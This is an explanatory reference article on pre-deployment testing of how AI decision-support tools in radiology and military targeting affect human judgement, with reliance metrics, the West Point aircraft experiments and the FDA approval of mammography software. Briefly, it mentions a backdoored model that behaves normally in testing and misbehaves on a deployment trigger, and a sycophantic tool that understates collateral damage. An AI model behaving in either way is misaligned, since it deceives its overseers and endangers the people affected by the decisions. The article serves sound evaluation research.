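# Testing AI decision-support tools for their effect on human judgement before deployment

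## What a test of human judgement has to establish

An AI decision-support tool gives information or recommendations to a person who makes the formal decision. Hospitals use such tools to read scans, and armed forces use them to sort intelligence and propose targets. Before deployment, developers commonly measure a tool's accuracy by comparing its output with known answers. This comparison doesn't show whether the person using the tool will still look at the evidence herself, notice when the advice is wrong, and be able to decide without it. In a test of human judgement, evaluators try to find this out before deployment by observing typical users as they make decisions with and without the tool.

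### Two tools, and what they leave to the person

In the simplest clinical case, software examines a chest CT scan, draws a box round a small lung nodule and scores the likelihood of cancer. A radiologist then decides whether to recommend a biopsy, ask for another scan in a few months, or dismiss the nodule as an old scar. She may also have a scan from another hospital, which the software never received, showing that the nodule was no smaller five years earlier.

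The military counterpart is a ranked target list. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how one might work. Analysts ask the tool to find and prioritise targets in an area. It combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians, and returns a list that gives each target a confidence level, sources and an estimate of collateral damage. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The one munition available has a larger blast radius. The officer, the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

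No accuracy figure settles that trade. Even where a right answer exists, accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the final decision, and a little arithmetic shows why. Take yes-or-no decisions. Let $e$ be the tool's error rate, $r$ the share of cases that the person gets right when the advice is right, and $s$ the share that the person gets right when the advice is wrong. The share of correct final decisions is then

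$$A = (1-e)\,r + e\,s$$

The tool's accuracy determines only its error rate, $e$. In an invented example, the software is wrong on 10 scans in 100. A radiologist who always follows it gets 90 right. A second, who accepts all the correct advice and catches half the errors, gets 95. A third, who distrusts the software, also catches half the errors but rejects a fifth of the correct advice, and gets 77.

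Whether a product counts as decision support depends partly on how people use it. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of authority for clinical AI. In monitoring, the AI observes a clinician's reasoning and gives feedback without influencing the current decision. In augmentation, its output is one of several inputs to the clinician's reasoning. In automation, it replaces the clinician's work at that step, and people verify the result afterwards. Decision support is intended as augmentation, but a radiologist who opens a scan only to confirm the box the tool has drawn is using it as automation. A test has to establish, among other things, whether users do this.

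### Following too much, following too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to take the absence of a warning as reassurance, instead of checking for oneself. A radiologist who skims a scan because the tool drew no box on it makes the same mistake as one who accepts a false box. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect the bias to be worst where a tool combines several steps of analysis into a single recommendation and the work is fast, though they offer no measurements of operators. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting correct advice. Algorithm aversion is a general tendency to reject advice from machines.

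In the formula, automation bias lowers $s$ and under-reliance lowers $r$. A warning label that makes users more suspicious may well raise $s$ and lower $r$, so a tester who reports only one of them can reward a bad design. A user's trust may also vary from case to case. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list confirmation bias, which makes operators more likely to accept output that fits what they already expected. The same analyst could accept a wrong recommendation because he expected it and resist a correct one because he didn't.

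All this makes the rate of agreement between person and tool very hard to interpret, though it is the easiest thing to record. Suppose two radiologists each agree with the software on 100 scans, and the software is right every time. One reads every image and reaches the same conclusion, while the other just clicks "accept", yet their records are identical. A third radiologist might defer to the software because she knows it outperforms her on this type of nodule, but would stop deferring if the patient's history gave her reason to. She is also using judgement, about when to trust the tool. She differs from the colleague who just clicks "accept" in what she would do if something were wrong, and 100 scans on which the software is right can't reveal that difference.

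### Whose autonomy, and what counts as appropriate

The capacity to be tested is cognitive autonomy, which is a person's ability to form, defend and revise a judgement on their own reasons, with or without the tool's advice. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) sets a similar requirement, that human decision-makers keep independent judgement when they interact with AI. Cognitive autonomy includes the ability to revise a judgement as much as the ability to resist advice, because someone who ignores every recommendation is independent of the tool but may still judge badly.

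A test of human judgement has to distinguish a person's cognitive autonomy from the autonomy of a machine. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A target list is not autonomous in this sense because it cannot fire anything, but an analyst who approves its entries without reading them contributes no judgement. Older models of human-computer interaction obscure this possibility because, as *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) points out, they often put machine autonomy and human control at opposite ends of one scale. The paper proposes two axes instead, one for how much of the decision-making a person delegates and one for how much analytical effort the person still puts in. Under this model, a user can delegate a great deal and still think hard.

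The term "appropriate" judgement comes from the debate about weapons. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required designs that let the people in charge of a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The reissued directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept the phrase. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called it a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks, and the Arms Control Association complained that the department had again failed to clarify it. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, several states in those talks have pressed for binding language on human judgement and control across a weapon's life cycle, while the United States has held to its flexible standard. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90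 days in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), but no new text had appeared publicly by early October.

The phrase is deliberately vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level of judgement changes with the weapon's environment. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, the phrase does not require manual control of a weapon, or even a human in the loop. A commander can satisfy it by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates alone.

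The phrase has gaps as a specification for a test, and the directive covers weapons, not decision support. The department requires that a design *allow* judgement, but operators may never exercise the judgement it allows. The policy paragraph also lists what testing, training and doctrine must give confidence in. Every item concerns the weapon, which must function as anticipated against an adapting enemy, complete engagements within the limits its commander intended or else stop or request operator input, and be robust against failure. The department does require an interface that trained operators readily understand, so that they can make "informed and appropriate decisions", but it sets no measure of those decisions.

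A tester needs a narrower definition of appropriate judgement, such as giving advice the weight its reliability deserves in the case at hand and taking account of what the tool cannot know. What counts as appropriate still depends on context, but a tester can fix the context. For weapons, Just Security lists the main factors as the system's function, the time available, the operating environment and the ways the system might fail. Once a test plan holds these constant, testers can give a defensible answer about how much weight the advice deserves.

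### Five things a tester can observe

Cognitive autonomy is a capacity that cannot be observed directly, so this reference breaks it into behaviours and circumstances: forming a view without the advice, catching wrong advice, considering options the tool did not offer, having the time and authority to disagree, and keeping the skill. This is the reference's own working breakdown, not a standard from a regulator or the research literature.

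The tester withholds the tool's output until users have recorded a decision and their reasons, to see whether they can form a view of their own. The radiologist reads the scan without the tool's box on it, and the analyst ranks the targets from the raw intercepts and images. Without that record, the tester cannot tell whether a user who later agrees with the tool reached the same conclusion independently or simply accepted its output. The order matters because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue, a decision-support system structures the choice before the human considers it.

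To measure whether users catch wrong advice, a test needs cases in which the tester knows the advice is wrong. It also needs plenty of cases in which the advice is right, since a user who rejects everything will catch every error. The type of error matters too, because AI systems can be sycophantic, giving users the answers they would like. The memo's example is a collateral damage estimate that comes out too low when an accurate one would complicate the mission. An error like that raises no suspicion, so a test that includes only obvious errors will overstate how many errors users catch.

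A user might remove every false entry from a target list without asking whether to wait, keep watching or leave the targets alone. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) uses the term "cognitive governance" for who determines the goal, the criteria, the next step, when to stop and the final judgement. A person can hand most of the work to an AI and still determine all of these. An AI can also gain influence by framing the problem, even if its share of the work hardly changes. A tester can look for this influence by building scenarios in which the best option is missing from the tool's list and recording who proposes it.

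Time and authority depend more on the setting than on the user, which is a reason to measure them separately. An able analyst with eleven seconds per target may do no better than a careless one. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon anticipates in the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026 that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it. In the same report, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer promises to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Both can hold only if users still have enough time to judge, which a tester can check by giving them less and less time until they stop catching errors. Authority is harder to simulate. If a junior radiologist must write a justification when she overrides the software but not when she agrees with it, she has less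 freedom to disagree than her job description implies.

The last item, skill, is what people can still do without the tool. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that repeated deference will erode operators' ability to make complex assessments alone. To detect that, a tester has to measure unaided performance at the start and again after a period of use. Asking people about their abilities is not a substitute. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* points out that a three-wave survey by Zhu and colleagues (2026) could not establish a change in ability because it recorded perceived cognitive effects.

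Inspecting the tool alone will not establish any of the five. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) comes closest to trying, by scoring AI models on whether their behaviour supports users' autonomy. Models met 47.1% of the positive criteria for giving information in a way that preserves autonomy, and 34.4% on a benchmark for intruding on users' planning. These scores are worrying for anyone about to deploy a tool built on such a model, but they measure the models' behaviour, not the users' decisions, and the paper acknowledges that the long-term consequences for people remain unknown. Results from one group of users also may not apply to another. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* reports a human-subject study in which a three-minute lesson improved security-relevant decisions by 7.87 percentage points. If such a short lesson can change decisions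 that much, a test score applies only to users with preparation similar to that of the people tested.

### The objection that only outcomes matter

One might object that testers should measure only how many decisions are correct, because a patient wants the cancer found and gains nothing from the radiologist reaching the diagnosis by her own reasoning. On this view, if the tool is better than the doctors using it, protecting their autonomy by encouraging them to think for themselves will lead them to override good advice, and some patients will die as a result.

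Much of this is right. Appropriate judgement, as defined above, includes deferring to a tool that deserves it, and a test should not reward disagreement for its own sake. But outcomes in a test depend on the tool's error rate in that test. Two users, again with invented numbers, show this. The first always agrees with the tool, so $r = 1$ and $s = 0$. The second gets 95% of cases right when the advice is right and 60% when it is wrong. If the tool errs in 2% of the test cases, the first user scores 98% and the second 94.3%. If it errs in 20%, the first scores 80% and the second 88%. Their scores are equal at an error rate just under 8%. The tester's choice of cases therefore determines which user scores higher, even though $r$ and $s$ stay the same for both users.

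Error rates change between testing and deployment, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or an enemy learns to spoof a sensor. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a worse case, in which someone tampers with a model so that it behaves normally during testing and misbehaves once a trigger appears in deployment. If the test only counted outcomes, the operator who always agreed with the model would score highest, despite being the least able to notice when it began to misbehave.

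Testers often cannot reproduce the error rate of the field because they do not know it before deployment. Even when they do, matching the rate of a good tool produces far too few errors to estimate $s$. At a rate of 2%, a test of 200 cases contains about four. Testers therefore have a practical reason to add errors on purpose, but doing so can change $r$ and $s$, which are not fixed traits of a person. Users who meet a mistake in every fifth case will probably check harder than users who meet one in fifty, so a value of $s$ from an error-rich test may make users look better than they will be in the field. Testers should therefore report $r$ and $s$ separately, together with the error rate in the test and how long the users had already worked with the tool.

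## Measuring reliance: the two-stage experiment and the West Point study

Most researchers who study reliance on AI ask each person for two answers to the same case, one before the advice and one after it. The first answer shows what the person would have decided alone, which a tester cannot work out from how often users are right after good advice ($r$) and after bad advice ($s$).

### One case, two answers

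Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, because an advisor recommends and a "judge", who has already formed an opinion, decides. With an AI tool as the advisor, the two-stage protocol runs as follows:

1. The tester assembles cases with known answers and records the tool's advice on each.
2. The user studies a case without the advice and enters a first decision.
3. The screen shows the advice, sometimes with an explanation or a confidence level.
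4. The user keeps or changes the first decision.
5. The tester compares the first decision, the advice and the final decision with the known answer.

The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of reliance experiments, lists the labels researchers give these combinations. The conventional labels depend only on the advice and the final decision. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer and colleagues, 2023) also uses the first decision, and labels only the four combinations in which only the person or only the tool was right at the start. The last column gives counts for an invented test, explained below.

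| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Conventional label | Schemmer and colleagues' label | Cases in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | None | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | None | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | 36 |
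| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | 14 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | None | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | None | 112 |

Under the conventional scheme, all 112 cases in the bottom row count as appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave them out because agreement between two right answers does not show how the person treats advice. A third scheme, technology dominance, labels all eight combinations by whether the tool's influence helped or harmed. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), this scheme expresses that influence in odds ratios instead of proportions.

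### A worked example

Suppose a radiologist reads 200 scans and answers yes or no on each. Her first answer is right on 140 of them and the tool's advice is right on 160. If their errors are independent, both are right on 112 scans and both are wrong on 12. She is wrong and the tool is right on 48 scans, and the reverse is true on 28.

She switches to the right advice on 36 of the 48, so her relative AI reliance is 0.75. She keeps her right answer against wrong advice on 14 of the 28, so her relative self-reliance is 0.50. On the remaining 124 scans the advice matches her first answer, and she keeps that answer. She ends with 140 + 36 − 14 = 162 right answers, which raises her accuracy from 70% to 81%.

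A hospital would probably be pleased with 11 points. Yet she abandoned half of the correct judgements that the tool contradicted, and whether she comes out ahead depends on how rarely the tool contradicts one. Let $h$ be her accuracy alone, $a$ the accuracy of the advice, $p$ her relative AI reliance and $q$ her relative self-reliance. With independent errors, the advice changes her accuracy by

$$G = (1-h)\,a\,p \;-\; h\,(1-a)(1-q)$$

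The first term counts the mistakes she corrects because of the tool's advice, and the second counts the right answers she abandons because of it. With her figures, the two are equal when the advice is about 61% accurate. If the tool is only 60% accurate and her habits stay the same, she gains 27 right answers and loses 28. Her final accuracy is 69.5%, slightly lower than it would be without the tool. She might become warier once she noticed how often the tool was wrong, but a new user has had little chance to notice.

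The assumption that the reader and the tool err independently is often false, since the same blurred image can mislead both. If all 40 of the tool's errors fell on scans that she also got wrong, there would be no cases in which she was right and the advice wrong, and the tester could not calculate relative self-reliance. This is one reason some clinical trials plant errors in the advice. Even 28 such cases give an imprecise estimate, since 14 out of 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

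### Seven measures of the same behaviour

Researchers have several other ways to summarise such a test. The table applies them to the radiologist and the 80% tool.

| Measure | Calculation | Her result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice, out of all cases | 174 of 200 (87%) | Whether she reached the answer herself, and whether it was right |
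| Switch rate | Changes to match the advice, out of first disagreements | 50 of 76 (66%) | Whether the change helped |
| Over-reliance | Wrong final decisions, out of cases with wrong advice | 26 of 40 (65%) | Whether the advice caused the error |
| Under-reliance | Wrong final decisions, out of cases with right advice | 12 of 160 (7.5%) | How she treats right advice that she disagrees with |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to the right answer, out of cases where she was first wrong and the advice right | 36 of 48 (75%) | Whether she accepts bad advice just as readily |
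| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept, out of cases where she was first right and the advice wrong | 14 of 28 (50%) | Whether she had reasons or was merely stubborn |
| Weight of advice | Change in a numerical estimate, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice | Needs numerical answers | Whether moving towards the advice was wise |

Weight of advice suits tasks whose answer is a number. If the radiologist first puts the chance of cancer at 40%, the tool gives 80% and she settles on 60%, she has moved half of the way to the tool's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. An average of 0.5 could mean that she always moves halfway, or that she fully adopts half of the tool's estimates and ignores the rest. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate.

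Researchers calculate "over-reliance" in more than one way. In the table, 12 of her 26 errors after wrong advice were mistakes she had already made before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that counts only right answers changed to wrong ones and divides them by all initial disagreements with the advice. By that formula, her over-reliance is 14 out of 76, or 18%. The same 200 decisions can therefore give a rate of 65% or 18%, so a hospital comparing two products' published over-reliance rates could mistake a difference in formulas for a difference between the products.

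The two relative measures are the most informative of the seven, but only when read together. Someone who switches at every disagreement has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and someone who never switches has scores of 0 and 1. Someone who switches at random in 70% of disagreements should score about 0.7 and 0.3. None of these people is judging the advice, and in all three cases the scores add up to 1. A sum above 1 suggests that the person switches more readily when the advice is right than when it is wrong. The radiologist's scores add up to 1.25, so she does distinguish right advice from wrong, though not very well.

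According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Schemmer and colleagues also require complementary performance for reliance to count as appropriate, meaning that the person with the tool must do better than either would alone. The radiologist at 81% just meets this requirement, since the tool alone scores 80%.

### How much to rely, and when

A more basic objection applies to all measures that grade each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose a tool is right 95 times in 100 on a certain kind of nodule, and the radiologist has no other information. Deferring to it is good judgement every time, including the five times it is wrong, but a score based on outcomes counts those five against her.

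Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, answer this by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker. The ideal decision-maker sees the same case, the person's first answer and the advice, knows how likely each is to be right given that information, and picks the better bet. The method needs four scores:

- $R_0$, the score from always following either the person's first answers or the tool, whichever does better overall;
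- $R$, the score of the ideal decision-maker;
- $R_m$, the score of an ideal decision-maker who must accept the advice as often as the real person did, but may choose the best cases in which to do so;
- $B$, the score that the real person achieved.

The gap between $R$ and $R_0$ is the most that human judgement could add. Guo and colleagues divide the person's shortfall into two parts, each as a share of that gap:

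$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0} \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Reliance loss is the performance lost by accepting advice too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by accepting it in the wrong cases.

The radiologist relied on the tool almost exactly as often as she should have, but often in the wrong cases. Following the tool on every scan would score 80%. An ideal decision-maker, who always knew whether the tool or the radiologist was right, would score 94%, because both are wrong on only 12 scans. That person would side with the tool in 48 of the 76 disagreements. The radiologist did so in 50, and would have scored 93% if she had chosen those 50 ideally. She scored 81%, so she gained only one of the 14 points that judgement could have added. She lost one point by relying on the tool slightly too often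 and twelve by relying on it in the wrong cases, so telling her to be more sceptical would help very little.

The 94% is too high, because nobody could always tell from the scan alone which answer was right. Guo and colleagues treat a figure calculated this way as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and let the ideal decision-maker learn only which recommendation does better in each group. The true ceiling lies between the two bounds, and a small test will not show precisely where.

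Guo and colleagues re-analysed earlier experiments using this distinction, which changed the diagnosis. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had given people questions from the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the advice did not improve the results, and the researchers suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues found that people did accept the advice more often than the ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a tool far better at the task than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers, so the experiment was poorly suited to detecting a human contribution.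 Any test in which the user knows nothing that the tool doesn't has the same defect.

More recent results fit the pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance, and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If most of the advice is right, an overall score can rise simply because people follow advice more often. A vendor could still present the rise as proof that the explanations improve judgement.

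The framework has limits that matter for decision support. The ideal decision-maker can only choose between the person's answer and the tool's, so an officer who rejects both and proposes waiting gets no credit. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that discrimination loss can come from misjudging the tool or from misjudging oneself, and their method doesn't separate the two.

### Who takes part in these experiments, and why asking about trust is not enough

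Raees and Papangelis searched for studies from 2018 to 2025 that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and only 22 of the 729 search results qualified. Twenty of the 22 used a two-stage or longer sequence of decisions. The studies had no standard measure of reliance. Ten used the conventional measures, ten used those of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used technology dominance.

The participants are a bigger problem, because twenty of the studies relied on novices, mostly crowd workers paid to complete online tasks. Novices are hard to justify in a test of professional judgement, since people without expertise have few reasons to question the advice. Seven studies simulated the AI, which is reasonable when the experimenter needs to control its errors. The tasks included classifying birds, completing mazes and spotting deceptive hotel reviews. The review also found that most experiments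 captured one-off interactions, which cannot show how reliance changes after users have watched a tool succeed and fail for a month.

All but two of the 22 studies also asked participants about their attitudes, such as how much they trusted the tool or how confident they felt. Questionnaires are cheap, but the review gives several reasons why they cannot replace a behavioural test. People may say they trust a tool merely because it tends to agree with them, and they may rely on a tool they distrust because their job leaves them no choice. Trust is also a general attitude towards a tool, whereas appropriate judgement requires treating its good and bad advice differently, case by case.

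*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated only loosely with how often they followed its advice ($r = 0.425$). The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour ($R^2 = 0.181$). People can also follow advice often without following it well. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance on the system, so a developer who treated high ratings as success would tend to give lower scores to the people who checked the evidence.

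### Friendly or enemy: the aircraft experiments

Military users hardly appear in this literature. The main exceptions are two linked experiments in which people identify aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the first, a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, received advice, and could then change their answer.

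Horowitz and Kahn studied how a person's background in AI affects reliance, using an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. People at the bottom of the index switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% further up the index and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they have. More self-confident participants also switched less often. Those who had got every practice question right switched 18% of the time, against more than 25% for those who had got none right.

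The curve suggests a bias but doesn't establish one, because it counts all switches, and switching to correct advice is not a bias. It also rests on few respondents at the upper end, since the average score on the index was 0.23 out of 1 and only 25 of 9,016 respondents fully answered both knowledge questions. Horowitz and Kahn give better evidence of judgement in an appendix, where they count how many switches turned a wrong answer into a right one and how many did the opposite. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, the share of good switches rose with AI background, from around 50% to nearly 70%.

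*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. The researchers emailed all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

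Participants learned to recognise aircraft by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They completed five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds, five easier and five harder. In the test rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was obscured. In the harder rounds one of the three features was completely hidden, so no one could confirm the answer by eye.

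After each first answer, the software assigned one of nine conditions at random. In eight, a "team member" gave advice. This adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and was either right or wrong. Participants were then reminded of their first answer and could confirm or change it. In the ninth condition, they were told that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

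Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice in 20 of 516 such rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, so nobody could make this error. When the researchers considered only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). On either calculation the cadets made the error less than half as often. The difference would probably be larger if the calculation included only rounds in which the error was possible. Participants could make it only when their first answer was right, and the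 public, who had lower practice scores, probably gave fewer right first answers.

One explanation is that cadets changed their minds less. Kahn and colleagues report switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in their summary tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in their text, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Cadets switched much less in both sets of figures. They also had more reason to keep their first answers, since they averaged 77% in the practice rounds. The public averaged 52% on a two-way choice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, which suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation.

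The published figures for rejected good advice don't settle whether the cadets were discerning or just stubborn. Kahn and colleagues put "algorithm aversion" at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But random assignment should have made the advice right in about half of the rounds, or roughly 258 of the cadets' 516. A count of 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice, on a task they were good at. More likely, the count includes every round in which a cadet was already right and had nothing to change. If so, it is a poor measure of under-reliance. On the same reasoning, cadets switched to right advice in about 29 rounds and to wrong advice in 20, while for the public the figures are about 78 and 143. This is some evidence that the cadets were discerning,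 but it is inferred from small numbers. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for each group would answer the question directly.

The cadets responded to information about testing. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rates were nearly identical (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference to either group. Kahn and colleagues read the cadets' response as a sign of properly calibrated confidence. It would be sensible if the label were true, but in this experiment the software chose right and wrong advice at random whatever the label said, so the cadets were responding to the adviser's claimed reliability rather than its actual reliability.

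The questionnaires would not have predicted these results. Cadets scored slightly higher than the public on the trust index (0.61 against 0.59), yet wrong advice misled them half as often. The answers to one item fitted the results better, as cadets on balance disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. In the adjusted analysis, neither trust nor AI background significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

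That last result also weakens the most hopeful reading of the study, that West Point's AI education protects its cadets. The cadets did know more about AI, with an average background score of 0.41 against 0.25. But since AI background did not predict the error, the difference may be due to something else, such as how the cadets were selected, their military training, their motivation or a habit of taking tests seriously. The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, but they say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. To prove it, researchers would have to randomly assign comparable people to receive the training or not.

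The experiment resembles the work of a targeting cell less than its subject suggests. The participants were cadets rather than officers, they saw a drawing with three features rather than a fused intelligence picture, and the median participant finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. The experiment also tested only one of the two forms of automation bias. Participants could follow a wrong recommendation, but they had no chance to miss something because the machine failed to flag it.

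### What the first answer does to the second

The two-stage protocol affects the behaviour it measures. Asking for a first answer makes the user examine the case, which an over-reliant user fails to do in ordinary work. Designers sometimes require a first answer for this reason. They call such devices cognitive forcing functions, and Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that have improved reliance. A radiologist whose everyday software opens each scan with the box already drawn may look harder in the test than she does at work, in which case the test will overstate her relative self-reliance.

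The test could also err in the other direction, by exaggerating under-reliance. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, especially if the screen reminds them of it, as it did at West Point.

Evidence on the size of either effect is scarce. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked online participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the tool's prediction along with the question, and the other answered first, then saw the prediction and could revise. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. When Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data, the group that answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first brought people closer to the right overall amount of reliance but did not help them tell which advice to rely on. This is one re-analysis of one crowdsourced experiment, and radiologists or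 intelligence analysts could react differently.

A tester can measure the distortion by randomly assigning users to two groups. One group answers before seeing the advice, and the other sees the advice immediately, as it would in the finished product. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can be calculated only for the first group, because they depend on a first answer. But $r$ and $s$ require only the advice and the final decision, so the tester can compare them across both groups. If users catch 60% of wrong advice when they answer first and 40% when they don't, the 40% is the better forecast for the field, and the difference shows how much it might help to design the product to require a first answer.

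A third group should answer twice with no advice in between. People sometimes change their minds on a second look, and without this group the tester will attribute all of those changes to the tool. The West Point control condition could not provide this comparison because participants in it answered only once. This correction is unnecessary for a product that withholds advice until the user has answered, because its users will follow the same sequence at work as in the test.

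## Mammography: what reader studies predicted and what happened in clinics

Computer-aided detection (CAD), a decision-support tool used in breast screening, has a long record in both tests and routine work. In screening, a radiologist examines mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breasts, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. CAD software marks suspicious spots on the images for the radiologist to check. It spread through American clinics before anyone had measured on a large scale how it affected radiologists' decisions.

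### Approval by counting marks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such product, the ImageChecker, on 26 June 1998. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the software was meant to draw the radiologist's attention to regions of the mammogram only after she had finished her initial reading. The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reports that an FDA medical officer expected the software to mark 31–44% more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists were then identifying.

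The evidence for a rival product, Second Look, shows how such estimates came about. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) describes the calculation:

1. The investigators collected 377 mammograms that radiologists had read as normal or benign, from women who had a cancer diagnosis within the next two years.
2. Three other radiologists re-read them without knowing the outcome. At least one of the three recommended further tests in 313 cases, and in 177 of these the suspicious spot was where the cancer later appeared.
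3. The software marked the cancer in 62.7% of the 177, or 111 cases.
4. A radiologist might see a correct mark and dismiss it. To allow for this, the investigators weighted each marked cancer by the share of the three radiologists who had picked it out unaided, which left 80.3 cancers.
5. They divided this by 306, the largest number of missed cancers that could have been visible, and got 26.2%.

The FDA concluded that using Second Look had reduced missed cancers by at least 26.2%, but no radiologist used Second Look in the calculation. The weighting in step 4 stands in for human judgement, and it is less cautious than it looks because the three radiologists were in a suspicious frame of mind. Between them they flagged 83% of the mammograms, and in 136 cases they flagged only spots where no cancer later appeared. A busy radiologist in a clinic would probably dismiss more of the marks.

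In a further study, which did involve users, ten radiologists read 3,946 routine mammograms, recorded a decision on each, then looked at the software's marks and decided again. They recommended further tests for 16.6% of the women before seeing the marks and 17.2% afterwards, an increase that the FDA judged insignificant. In the months before the study, however, the same radiologists had recommended further tests for only 13.3%. The FDA attributed this gap to the natural variability of reading, but taking part in the study, or knowing that the software would check them, may have made the radiologists more cautious from the start. The gap is about six times as large as the measured effect of the marks. Comparing decisions made minutes apart cannot detect it, because the radiologists' rate had already risen before they made either decision.

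A study of 12,860 women at a Texas breast centre used the same before-and-after design. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography* that the centre found 20% more cancers with the software, with no harmful rise in recalls.

### How a multi-reader, multi-case study works

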